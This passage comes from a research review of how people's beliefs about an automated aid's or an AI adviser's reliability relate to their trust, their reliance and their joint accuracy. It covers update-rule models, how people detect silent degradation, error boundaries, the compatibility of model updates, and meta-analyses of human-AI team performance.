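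### Trust, reliance, accuracy and missed failures

Whether belief or actual reliability had the larger effect depends on the outcome measured, and for trust, neither consistently did. The mine-detection participants trusted an unchanged recogniser more when they knew about its false alarms, and an explanation had a similar effect in 2003. The driving study suggests that large differences in reliability also affect trust, but trust can be slow to change when a single aid gets better or worse. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, a 2024 experiment, trust did not change significantly over the session or differ significantly between people whose aid was improving and those whose aid was deteriorating.

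A 2025 experiment, *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave people immediate feedback on their performance with an aid whose reliability changed. Their trust depended on how reliable the aid was at the beginning, then fell whether the aid improved or deteriorated, but their accuracy rose and fell with the aid's reliability. Because trust fell in both cases, it cannot explain why accuracy moved in different directions, so the changes in accuracy must have come mainly from the changes in the aid.

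Descriptions and labels affect people's reliance on an aid early, when they have little else to go on. Over a longer period, the aid's record seems to affect reliance more, although the aviators are a counterexample. Schuler combined experiments in which people did another task while working with an aid, and found that the more often alarms were right, the more often people followed them without checking. The same was true of the aid's silence, and people checked less as the aid got better. In later experiments, people's acceptance of advice also followed an aid's true reliability.

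Perception still matters to reliance, because people who follow an aid's answer without checking it can respond to its reliability only through what they have seen or heard of it. The experiments cast doubt on the importance of the percentage people state when a researcher asks how reliable the aid is. Barg-Walkow and Rogers's participants stated different percentages but behaved much alike, perhaps because their behaviour responded to the errors and successes they had all seen, while their stated percentages still leaned towards the figure they had heard.

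Actual reliability has the larger demonstrated effect on accuracy, both in the combined analyses by Wickens and Dixon and by Rein and colleagues and in the 2025 feedback experiment. Experiments that changed only the information given to users found no comparable gain, but in most of them belief had little chance to affect accuracy. The sonar recogniser was no better than its users, and the warehouse introductions hardly changed use. A fair comparison would need an aid much better than its users, and users reluctant to follow it, as in Dzindolet's reward choices.

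Belief may matter most for noticing that an aid has failed. In a 1997 experiment by Chappell, described by Mayer and colleagues, some participants first spent a day using a perfect version of a failure-detection aid. All participants then used a 90% reliable version. Those who had used the perfect version were less likely to notice the first failures. The aid was equally reliable for both groups on the day of the test, so the difference came from their earlier experience. Participants who had used the perfect version probably expected the aid not to fail, but they could also have formed a habit of not checking it because checking had been pointless.

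More reliable aids can encourage such habits. In the driving study by Li and colleagues, people rated their own awareness of the situation at 3.26 out of 5 with the 50% reliable system and 2.74 with the perfect one, and one participant said she had virtually stopped watching the road by the last few drives. Nobody using the perfect system faced a failure, so the study does not show whether they would have missed one. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* summarises research by Merritt and colleagues that did include failures, using an aid whose reliability changed over time. People who adjusted their estimates and their trust to those changes were not significantly better at catching the aid's failures, or at the task as a whole. Expecting a failure may make people look for it, but they cannot work out when to look from a more accurate estimate of how often failures happen.

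## Since 2017: how estimates change after each success or failure

When researchers ask for an estimate only once, at the end of a session, they can't tell how the user arrived at it. A user who answers 70% may have thought so all along, or may have thought 90% until the aid made two mistakes just before the questionnaire. When researchers ask after every case, they can match each change in the estimate to the success or failure that came before it, and compare the estimate with what the user does with the next piece of advice.

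In Lee and Moray's 1992 study, operators rated their trust after each trial, but they met only two pump faults in 50 trials. Since about 2017, researchers have used this method more often and with many more errors per session. Its drawback is that asking people 120 times how reliable an aid is makes them pay attention to its record. Ordinary users are not asked, and they probably follow that record less closely.

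### Ship classification with an aid whose reliability changed

Hutchinson, Strickland, Farrell and Loft used the method in *The perception of automation reliability and acceptance of automated advice*, published online in 2022. Students applied rules to classify ships on a display into six types. For each ship they gave an answer and their confidence in it, then saw the aid's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. After learning the correct answer, they moved a slider to show how likely they thought the aid was to be right about the next ship.

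For the first 40 ships, the aid was right 90% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. For the remaining 80, it was right 75% of the time for both groups, and nobody told the students about the change. The students underestimated the aid's reliability at first. Their estimates then moved toward 75% without reaching it, and they lowered them after each error.

In this experiment, the students were wrong to lower their estimate of the aid after an error. During the 75% phase, the aid was right on exactly six ships in every block of eight, so after an error on the first ship it would be right on six of the other seven (86%), but after a success on only five (71%). The aid was therefore slightly more likely to be right about the next ship after an error than after a success. The students could not have known this, and outside the laboratory an error often does mean more will follow, because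 a dirty sensor or a change in the weather affects many cases in a row.

In the group that began with the 60% aid, acceptance of its advice followed its true reliability more closely than it followed the estimates students had just given, even though they had not fully taken in the aid's record. This counts against the claim that perceived reliability matters more than actual reliability. However, students were more likely to accept advice when they thought the aid was better than they were. Dzindolet's framework uses the same comparison, and here, unlike in 2001, the researchers had measured how students rated both the aid and themselves.

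The two results are compatible. Someone who estimates the aid's reliability at 55% when it is actually 60% may still accept its advice about a ship they are unsure of, because they are even less confident in their own answer. The comparison can therefore predict acceptance well even if estimates of the aid are too low and slow to change, since much of the variation may come from how sure people are about each ship.

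As with compliance in the driving study by Li and colleagues, acceptance can follow an aid's true reliability even when people don't rely on the aid. A student who is right on 80% of ships and clicks "accept" only when the aid's answer matches their own will accept about 72% of the recommendations of a 90% aid and about 50% of those of a 60% aid, if their errors are independent. If the acceptance rate covers all ships, some of its closeness to true reliability comes from such matches. The finding is therefore good evidence that stated estimates don't control behaviour, but weaker evidence that people's reliance adjusts to true reliability in some other way.

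A second set of experiments, in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022), supports both findings. Acceptance again depended on how far people's estimate of the aid's reliability exceeded their confidence in their own classification. After a period of low reliability, estimates and acceptance rates diverged.

### Rules for learning from one case at a time

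A record of every estimate also lets researchers test exact rules for how people revise their estimates. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024), the same research group fitted several rules to the estimates of each of 240 participants from these experiments. Each rule uses the aid's successes and failures to predict the participant's estimate after every ship.

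Under Bayesian counting, which Wang and colleagues had earlier applied to automation, a user treats the aid's reliability as fixed and keeps a tally. The user begins as if they had already seen *p* successes and *q* failures, so that

estimate = (*p* + successes) / (*p* + *q* + all cases so far)

With *p* = 7.8 and *q* = 2.2, the estimate starts at 0.78, falls to 0.71 after one error and to 0.65 after a second. The order of events makes no difference, and each new case counts for less than the one before. After 100 cases, with the estimate at 90%, another error lowers it by less than one point. A user who followed this rule would be very slow to notice that a good aid had broken down.

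The delta rule gives new cases a constant influence. After each case,

new estimate = old estimate + *a* × (outcome − old estimate)

where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *a*, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. The user compares what happened with what they expected and moves part of the way toward it. The result is a weighted average of past cases in which older cases steadily fade. At a learning rate of 0.35, the latest case has 35% of the weight and the one before it 23%. At a rate of 0.03, the latest case has only 3%, but a case 23 steps back still has half the weight of the latest.

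No single learning rate suits an aid whose reliability sometimes changes. A low rate keeps the user's estimate steady but slow to reflect a breakdown, while raising the rate speeds up the response but also makes the estimate swing too far after ordinary bad luck. In the two-speed delta rule (Strickland and colleagues call it "two-kernel"), the user keeps both a slow estimate and a fast one, and normally reports the slow one. If the gap between them exceeds a threshold, which suggests that the aid's reliability has changed, the user reports the fast one.

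Under memory sampling, people judge the aid from one or more past cases they recall, rather than keeping a running estimate. Strickland and colleagues tried three versions. In the first, the user recalls a single past case, most probably a recent one. In the second, they recall either the latest case or the average of all cases so far. In the third, they recall what followed earlier occurrences of the latest short sequence, such as a success followed by an error, and predict the same outcome.

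Under the last rule, estimates change in steps. Gallistel and colleagues proposed, under the motto "if it ain't broke, don't fix it", that people keep an estimate until the evidence against it is strong enough, then discard the old record and start again from the point where they think the change occurred. Strickland and colleagues also included, as a baseline, a user who never changes their estimate.

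They compared the rules using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, because a rule with more parameters will fit almost any data better. The two-speed rule had the best total score in seven of the eight experimental conditions. In the other, memory sampling weighted toward recent cases scored best, but only because of one participant's unusual answers. The ordinary delta rule came second in five conditions. It could reproduce either the sharp reaction to the latest case or the gradual drift toward the aid's true reliability, but had trouble reproducing both at once.

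Bayesian counting did badly because it can't give recent events extra weight. Searching for matching sequences did even worse. Each block had a fixed number of errors, so a participant who relied on past sequences would have learned that a success is more likely after an error, but participants' estimates moved the other way.

### A worked example of the two-speed rule

In the group that began with a 90% reliable aid, the fitted values averaged 0.78 for the starting estimate, 0.03 and 0.35 for the learning rates, and 0.31 for the threshold. Suppose the aid makes two errors and then gets a ship right.

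| | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Gap | Reported estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| After one error | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| After a second error | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| After one success | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.74 |

The first error multiplies the slow estimate by 0.97 and the fast one by 0.65. This leaves a gap of 0.25 between them, which is below the threshold, so the user reports 0.76 and seems hardly to have noticed the error. The second error widens the gap to 0.40, and the reported estimate falls to 0.33. One success then brings the two estimates close enough that the reported estimate rises to 0.74.

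The reported estimate depends on how closely the errors follow one another. If a success had come between the two errors, the gap after the second would have been just under 0.30, and the reported estimate would have stayed at 0.74. So two aids that made the same number of errors could leave quite different impressions if one aid's errors came in pairs.

These numbers are rounded group averages and are only illustrative. The threshold of 0.31 may not describe any participant, since it could be the average of some people who switched readily and others who almost never did. Estimates also scattered around the fitted values with a standard deviation of about 0.14, so a drop from 0.78 to 0.76 would be too small to notice in a real participant. The starting value is also a doubtful measure of what people believed beforehand, because it was 0.78 in one group and 0.58 in the other, although neither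 had yet seen the aid perform. It probably reflects some very early learning.

With these values, the rule also underestimates reliability somewhat. If the slow estimate is above 0.69, the fast one can't exceed it by 0.31 without passing 1, so a switch can only lower the reported figure. By a rough calculation that assumes errors are independent, the average report would be one or two percentage points too low for a 90% reliable aid and three or four points too low for a 75% reliable one. The rule has the same learning rates for errors and successes, so it underestimates without any special memory for errors or any belief that machines are perfect. But none of the rules compared had a separate learning rate for errors, so the results can't rule out that people give errors extra weight.

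### Differences between people

The two-speed rule came out ahead in the group totals, but individual participants varied a great deal. For 83% of participants, one rule clearly fitted better than all the others. Among these people, the two-speed rule best described between 17% and 48%, depending on the condition. Stepwise change best described up to 37%, and Bayesian counting no more than 9%. In the condition where the aid's reliability dipped from 90% to 70% for 40 ships and then recovered, the no-learning baseline best described 47%. Some of those people may have been inattentive, but leaving an estimate unchanged is also a reasonable response to a small, temporary dip.

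The groups' average estimates may never have fully reached 75% partly because they included non-learners, who barely adjusted their estimates. Even someone with a slow learning rate of 0.03 would close more than 90% of the gap in 80 ships.

Two other papers also treat the difference between learners and non-learners as important. An average learning rate of 0.03 can mean that everybody learns slowly, or that a few people learn quickly and the rest don't learn. *Learning to Trust* (2026) fitted a trial-by-trial model of how people translate an AI's stated confidence into an estimate of its accuracy. When the AI reported 50% confidence, participants initially assumed it was right about 65% of the time. The model predicted 75% of their decisions, compared with 50% for guessing, and the paper plots separate curves for people who learned from experience and people who did not. *The Belief Update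 Gate* (2026) argues that models of repeated work with AI should allow for change over time and differences between people, and sets out to separate inertia from learning.

### How much underestimation comes from the response scale?

The students reported their estimates on a slider that ran from 0 to 100% and returned to 50% before each answer. Both features could make people seem to underestimate a good aid even if they judged it perfectly.

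On a slider that ends at 100%, a participant who believes that an aid is 90% reliable can err much further downward than upward. If their answers scatter as widely as in the fitted model, their average answer will be about 84%. The same scatter hardly affects someone who believes that the aid is 60% reliable, and it lowers an average belief of 75% by only about one point. The ceiling would therefore make people seem to underestimate the best aids most, and to see less difference between good and mediocre aids than they do.

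Starting at 50% may add to this through anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an initial value. If people moved the slider only nine tenths of the way to the figure they had in mind, a belief of 90% would become 86%. With the same scatter as before, the average report would be about 82%. A perfectly calibrated group could thus appear to underestimate a 90% aid by eight points. (The nine tenths is an assumption, since nobody has measured the anchoring in this task.)

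Strickland and colleagues allowed for the ceiling when they fitted their models. They also tested whether a systematic distortion in how people report probabilities would change their conclusions, and the two-speed rule still did best. But that test compared rules for how people learn, so it does not show how far the low reports reflected low beliefs. Researchers could find out by starting the slider at random positions, or by asking how many of the next 100 answers would be wrong.

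The slider can't easily explain how people reacted to the latest case, because it started from the same place after a success and after an error. But it may have affected which rule fit the data best. In Gallistel's experiments, the slider stayed where the participant had left it, so keeping an estimate took no effort and participants may not have bothered with small revisions. Forsgren and colleagues reanalysed those data with this in mind and found that delta rules could account for them best. Resetting the slider removes this reason to leave an estimate unchanged, but it makes people set the estimate again from scratch even when they haven't changed their minds.

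### Larger falls than rises

Trust ratings made after each case show a similar pattern of small rises and larger falls. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, the picture-recognition experiment, participants answered before and after seeing the aid's recommendation, which was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They then learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust from 0 to 100. On average, correct advice raised the rating by 1.2 to 1.9 points, and wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0 points.

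A failure can change a person's estimate of an aid's reliability more than a success does, even if the person weighs both equally. Under the delta rule, a failure lowers an estimate of 0.75 by 0.75 times the learning rate, while a success raises it by only 0.25 times the learning rate. The fall is three times the rise because the failure was more surprising. In the experiment, the falls were about 2.6 times the rises when the participant was wrong both before and after the advice, and about 3.1 times when the participant was right both times. The aids were right 80% of the time on average, so an asymmetry of this size can be explained without a bias against machines.

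The researchers found that the change in trust also depended on the final result. When participants had been right at first and the aid was wrong, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched to its answer and by 3.7 if they kept their own. The aid had made the same mistake in both cases, so the researchers see this as outcome bias. But participants may have switched mostly when they trusted the aid more, which left more room for their trust to fall.

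Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected a participant's wrong answer, but by only 1.2 points when the participant had already been right. This difference makes more sense as a judgment of the aid's usefulness than as an estimate of its reliability. Both cases are successes for the aid, but an aid that is right only when its user is right adds nothing to the joint result.

The small changes in trust after each success or failure added up to large differences between the aids. After 40 trials, average trust was 56.6 with the 70% aid, 73.8 with the 80% aid and 81.6 with the 90% aid. If every rise and fall had been of average size, trust in the 70% aid would have ended more than 40 points below trust in the 90% aid, because it failed eight more times. The actual gap was 25 points, so the changes probably shrank as trust approached a level that suited each aid's reliability,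 although the researchers detected no difference in the size of the changes between the three aids. Participants could evidently tell the more reliable aids from the less reliable ones. We can't tell from their final ratings whether they underestimated the aids, because a trust rating of 74 doesn't mean that a participant expected 74% of the answers to be correct.

### Aids that improve and aids that decline

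An aid that learns from new data may become more reliable while people are using it. Whether users notice seems to depend on how unreliable it was at the start. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people judge whether an image contained more blue or more orange. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for another. Trust in the declining aid started high and then fell. Trust in the improving aid also fell, even though participants became more accurate as it improved.

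In a second experiment, the aid's reliability started at 70% and reached 100% halfway through. Trust rose with it, but the team's accuracy fluctuated between 80% and 85% throughout, even though participants would have made no mistakes in the second half if they had followed the aid. So accuracy improved in the group whose trust fell but not in the group whose trust rose. This is the opposite of what one would expect if belief in the aid were the main influence on how well the team performed.

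Participants received no feedback on their answers, so they could judge the aid only by how often it agreed with them, which made learning difficult. For a user who is 75% accurate, raising the aid's accuracy from 50% to 100% raises agreement from 50% to 75%. For a user who is 60% accurate, the same improvement raises agreement only from 50% to 60%, which is easy to overlook. This may be why Rittenberg and colleagues found that reliability influenced trust more when people were confident in their own ability, assuming that confident people really were better at the task.

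Missing feedback can't be the whole explanation, because participants in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* got immediate feedback and their trust in an improving aid still fell. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) reports that people also had trouble following changes in the reliability of a simulated robot that sorted objects in virtual reality. The students who classified ships followed changes better, perhaps because they saw the aid's answer beside the correct one every time and had to state a probability rather than a degree of trust.

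But in the fluctuating-reliability experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues, a period of low reliability also lowered students' estimates for a long time after the aid was working well again. For some students, the aid's reliability alternated between 95% and 55% every 40 ships. For others, it dropped from 90% to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships and then returned to 90%.

Slow learning alone would produce much of this. If a user's estimate starts at 0.90 with a learning rate of 0.03, and the aid's reliability drops to 50%, the estimate will fall to about 0.62 after 40 ships. After another 40 ships at 90% reliability it will have recovered to 0.82, and after 80 to 0.88. A user who learns this way will underrate a repaired aid for dozens of cases, even if the failures do no lasting harm to their trust. To show that such harm occurs, researchers would need to follow people for longer after the aid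 recovers.

### Unannounced losses of 5 and 10 points

The drops in these experiments were mostly large, but in practice an aid may lose only a few points of reliability, with no warning. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* examines how large a loss has to be before people report it. Participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches for at least 60 training trials, then for 100 more in which the aid might have lost 5 or 10 points. They pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that the aid had got worse.

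From their responses, the researchers calculated the loss that would give an even chance of a report within a given number of trials.

| Trials watched | Loss needed, starting at 75% (points) | Loss needed, starting at 90% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 | 15.7 |
| 40 | 10.1 | 9.7 |
| 60 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| 80 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

The 20-trial figures are extrapolations because no aid lost more than 10 points. At 80 and 100 trials, people needed a clearly larger loss to report a failure in the aid that had started at 90%. The researchers suggest that a good early record leads people to dismiss the first extra errors as chance.

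Participants were more likely to report a failure in the 75% aid whether or not it had declined, but they were better at telling a real decline from an imagined one in the 90% aid. According to the fitted curves, a participant of average readiness to report would wrongly report a failure within 100 trials about 31% of the time if the 75% aid had not changed, and about 9% of the time if the 90% aid had not. With a real loss of five percentage points in reliability, the figures are 68% and 55%. The loss therefore raised the chance of a report by 37 points for the 75% aid and by 46 or 47 points for the 90% aid.

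Five extra errors in 100 cases are easier to notice in the better aid, which normally makes ten errors, than in the worse one, which normally makes 25. The worse aid's error count also varies more by chance.

Even so, a user of the 90% aid has only slightly more than a 50% chance of reporting a five-point drop in reliability within 100 cases, and these participants were specifically assigned to watch for it. Until users notice the drop, they have no reason to change how much they rely on the aid, so the drop directly lowers the team's performance.

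## Since 2019: AI advisers and the accuracy of joint decisions

Around 2019, computer scientists took up the question again for a new kind of aid, the learned classifier. This is a program that learns from past examples to sort cases into categories, such as patients who will or won't return to hospital within 30 days. Nobody writes its rules by hand, so even its developers may not know where it will go wrong. They may also replace it with a new version once users have got used to the old one. But its mistakes can follow a pattern. If it fails mainly on older patients with high blood pressure, a doctor who has noticed this can overrule it for those patients and follow it for the rest. Most earlier experiments did not measure this kind of knowledge, because they asked users for a single estimate of an aid's reliability.

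### Knowing when an AI errs

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines an AI's error boundary as the division between the cases the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. A user's mental model of the AI is their idea of where that boundary lies. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes the simplest mental model as a rule that sorts cases into those where the user trusts the AI and those where they don't.

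To study how people learn when to trust an AI, Bansal and colleagues had online workers play a game in which they decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer. Workers could accept it or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. They gained 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one and got nothing for computing. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could earn money only by learning when Marvin erred.

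With these payoffs, accepting Marvin's recommendation is worthwhile only if Marvin has more than an 80% chance of being right. Suppose that in every 100 objects, Marvin gets the 20 small circles wrong and the other 80 objects right. A worker who knows only that Marvin is 80% reliable can expect to earn nothing, whether they accept everything or compute everything. A worker who has noticed that Marvin gets small circles wrong computes those, accepts the rest and earns $3.20.

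On average, workers did learn. In one such game, a worker began by overruling Marvin on small red circles, mistakenly accepted its advice on small blue ones, and realised only after about 45 rounds that colour made no difference. Workers earned less when Marvin's errors followed two patterns instead of one (for example, red squares as well as small circles). They also generally earned less when each object had more visible features.

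Workers found it hardest to learn when the AI adviser, Marvin, would err if its errors could occur both on objects that fitted the pattern and on objects that didn't. In one version, Marvin erred on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that didn't, and the share of workers who chose correctly stayed near 50%. When Marvin erred only on objects that fitted the pattern, that share rose over time, even if Marvin sometimes got those objects right.

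Poor learning may not be the only reason for the difference, because scattered errors make an AI less useful even to a worker who understands its error pattern perfectly. If Marvin is 80% reliable overall but has the 85% and 15% error rates, such a worker can expect to earn only about 93 cents per 100 objects, compared with $3.20 when the pattern is exact.

The experiments support the conclusion that equally accurate systems can produce different team results, but the game greatly simplified the problem. Each version had 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless players, which probably also removed some who tried but failed to learn. Workers also had no skill at the task, whereas a doctor can sometimes spot a wrong recommendation without knowing anything about the classifier's usual errors.

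Outside this game, the evidence that better mental models cause better results is weaker. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting (Extended Abstract)* reports that people who won more often had better estimates of their AI partner's abilities. The researchers asked about those abilities after play, so the better estimates could be a result of winning as well as a cause of it.

### Updates that raise accuracy and hurt the team

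In a companion study, Bansal and colleagues reported that updating an AI to a more accurate version can reduce team performance if the new version makes new errors on cases where users had learned to trust the old one.

The game's payoffs show how this can happen. Suppose an update fixes Marvin's errors on small circles but introduces errors on ten large red squares in every 100 objects, so its reliability rises from 80% to 90%. A worker who keeps the old habits still computes the 20 small circles, which is no longer necessary, and accepts the other 80 objects, ten of which are now wrong. Their earnings fall from $3.20 to $1.20.

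Telling the worker about the new reliability would help only a little. A worker who hears "90%" and accepts every recommendation earns $2.00, still less than before the update. To benefit from the better AI, the worker has to learn about the red squares, and can then earn $3.60.

Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility by the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. In this example it is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. They recommend training new versions to avoid fresh errors on such cases, even if this makes them somewhat less accurate overall. A small loss of accuracy can be worthwhile if users know the old version well. This training would not help new users, who have no habits to unlearn, unless it also made the errors easier to learn.

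### The combined results

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

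This average combines two opposite results. Teams beat both people and the AI when people were the better of the two, scoring 0.46 standard deviations above people alone, but fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI when the AI was better. Blindly mixing the two sets of answers could not beat both, so the first result is evidence that people can often tell good advice from bad. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are better at recognising when to follow the AI.

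They illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used AIs with the same accuracy in several tasks. Some participants also saw descriptions of how the AI performed on particular kinds of cases. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) sets out this approach.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
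| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

For hotel reviews, knowing how accurate they and the AI were overall would have been enough for people to improve the result. The AI was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%, so people who knew this could have always followed the AI and scored four points higher than the teams did. For birds, the same reasoning would have lowered accuracy. People were better classifiers than the AI, but if they had ignored it for that reason, they would have scored 81%, nine points below what the teams achieved by using some of its answers.

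The meta-analysis did not compare users' beliefs, so it does not show how much of the shortfall came from underestimating good AIs. On average, neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference, but the type of task did. Teams performed 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone when choosing among fixed options. They performed 0.19 standard deviations better when creating something such as a text or an image, although that gain could have been due to chance.

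Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that these experiments gave people little chance to learn. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that a typical study had a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on which decisions were right. Only ten of the 74 gave such feedback. Participants in the other 64 could judge the AI only by how often it agreed with them, like the students who used the soldier detector.

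Teams performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone when people had explanations but no feedback. With both, teams performed 0.30 better, though the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Feedback made no detectable difference without explanations. This pattern makes sense if an explanation gives people a feature to watch and feedback lets them learn whether that feature predicts errors. But no study had varied feedback, and the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. The result is therefore a good reason to run that experiment, but only moderate evidence of its likely outcome.

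More recent AI has not removed the shortfall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. Teams performed 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the much smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two partners. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the extracted figures may be wrong, but the pattern matches the earlier one, which came from an almost entirely different set of studies. Teams fell furthest short when the AI was better than the person, and this will become more common as AI overtakes people at more tasks.

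### Overestimating what a larger AI can do

Two models from 2026 are meant to explain why a more capable AI might not improve the joint result, or might even make it worse. In the first, the user's belief about the AI affects how carefully they check its work.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, start from the finding that AI systems become more capable as developers increase their scale (model size and computing power). Workers may know that their firm has bought a larger system without knowing how much better it is at their own task. If they overestimate the effect of scale, each upgrade widens the gap between the performance they expect and the system's actual performance.

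In the model, a worker spends a fixed time setting up each project, the AI attempts it, and the worker then spends *t* hours reviewing the output and correcting it if necessary. If *c* stands for the AI's capability on the task,

chance that a project succeeds = 1 − e^(−(*c* + *t*))

The AI alone would succeed with probability 1 − e^(−*c*). More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker picks the review time they expect to produce the most successes, given their belief about *c*.

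Suppose setting up takes one hour and the worker believes *c* is twice its true value. The table shows the model's predictions for 100 hours of work.

| AI's success rate alone | Worker's belief about it | Review per project (hours) | Projects | Successful projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 1.15 | 47 | 31.8 |
| 18% | 33% | 0.53 | 65 | 33.8 |
| 29% | 50% | 0 | 100 | 29.3 |
| 29% | 29% (correct) | 0.61 | 62 | 38.2 |
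| 29% | 0% | 1.15 | 47 | 36.1 |

Replacing the AI that succeeds 18% of the time with the one that succeeds 29% of the time reduces output from 33.8 successful projects to 29.3, fewer than the worker would complete with no AI. The worker now believes that the AI succeeds half the time and concludes that review isn't worth the hours it takes. With a correct belief, they would have reviewed each project for about 37 minutes and completed 38.2 successfully. Output falls only over a certain range of AI capability. Once the worker has stopped reviewing altogether, any further improvement in the AI raises output.

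Underestimating the AI does far less damage here. Even a worker who thinks it useless achieves 36.1 successes, because the AI still does its share of the work and the worker only reviews more than necessary. Qi and Wang prove that a more capable AI never lowers output when the worker underestimates it, although the gains are smaller than they should be.

This asymmetry depends on the basic model's assumption that the AI attempts every project, whatever the worker thinks of it. That assumption rules out disuse, but a real worker who believed an AI was useless would probably not use it and would be back at 31.8.

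The model also counts only successes. If a failed project did harm, as an unreviewed legal brief with invented citations can, overestimation would be more harmful than the table indicates. Qi and Wang offer no new data, so their model shows that a better AI can lower output when workers hold mistaken beliefs about it, but not how often this happens. They also find that correcting workers' beliefs may not benefit their employer. A firm that pays for each use of the AI wants more review per project than workers would choose, so mild underestimation can raise the firm's profit.

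### Counting the same evidence twice

Users can also make less accurate decisions when they understand how capable an AI is. If a doctor and a classifier reach the same diagnosis from the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement adds little evidence, and a doctor who treats it as an independent second opinion will become too confident. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists treated AI predictions as independent of their own evidence and also gave the predictions too little weight. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance.

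Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a model that includes both mistakes. The worker and the AI each have a set of clues about a question with two possible answers. Overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the worker already has. Awareness is how far the worker allows for the overlap, and trust is the weight they give to the AI's evidence, where 1 is full weight. (Trust in this sense is a feature of how people decide, closer to reliance than to an attitude.)

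Let *U* and *A* be the amounts of evidence the user and the AI have. Someone who decides on their own evidence is right with probability Φ(√(*U*/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A user who ignores the overlap *v* and gives the AI trust *b* adds *b* times its evidence to their own. Their accuracy is then

team accuracy = Φ( (*U* + *b* × *A*) / √(2 × (*U* + *b* × (*b* + 2*v*) × *A*)) )

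The overlap appears only in the denominator, so at any given level of AI accuracy, more overlap means a less accurate team.

A worker with *U* = 1 is right 76.0% of the time alone. Suppose this worker already has nine tenths of the AI's clues, but ignores the overlap and trusts the AI fully. When *A* is 0.05, the AI is 56% accurate and the team is 75.7% accurate. Raising *A* to 0.30 increases the AI's accuracy to 65% but lowers the team's to 75.1%. With the stronger AI, the worker counts more clues twice, and when those clues are misleading, they now outweigh the clues that only the worker has.

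The team recovers to 76.0% only when the AI's own accuracy reaches about 74%, and above about 77% the AI is more accurate without the worker. Trusting the AI less would prevent the loss. With the 65% AI, a worker who gave its evidence a quarter of full weight would score 76.0%, the same as alone. Almost any worker who correctly accounted for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own would score about the same, since the best possible combination gives only 76.1%. The AI adds almost no new information, and a worker could not tell this from its accuracy, even if they knew that accuracy exactly.

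Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, a dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions, saw a response from one of two older language models, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, and could then change their answers. In the 2,199 cases they analysed, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with the AI's help, but workers gave the AI's evidence only 0.285 of the weight it deserved. Workers helped by GPT-4o were 85.1% accurate, below the 88.4% GPT-4o achieved alone, while those helped by Llama were 79.5% accurate, about the same as Llama's own 78.7%.

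Overlap was too low in these data for double counting to be the problem. At a trust of 0.285, the model predicts harm only if overlap exceeds about 86%, and Kong and colleagues estimated it at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. It was higher in mathematics, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral reasoning. Under the model, a better AI can make the team worse, but the data do not show this happening for this kind of work.

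To estimate how much accuracy was lost because workers trusted the AI too little, the researchers simulated a better-calibrated worker. When the worker and the AI disagreed, a statistical rule selected the answer more likely to be right, based on the worker's stated confidence and the AI's success rate on that question. The rule selected GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers. This raised accuracy by 2.6 points, to 87.7%, making up most of the 3.3 points by which the team had trailed the AI. With Llama, accuracy was 1.4 points lower under the rule than with the workers' own choices.

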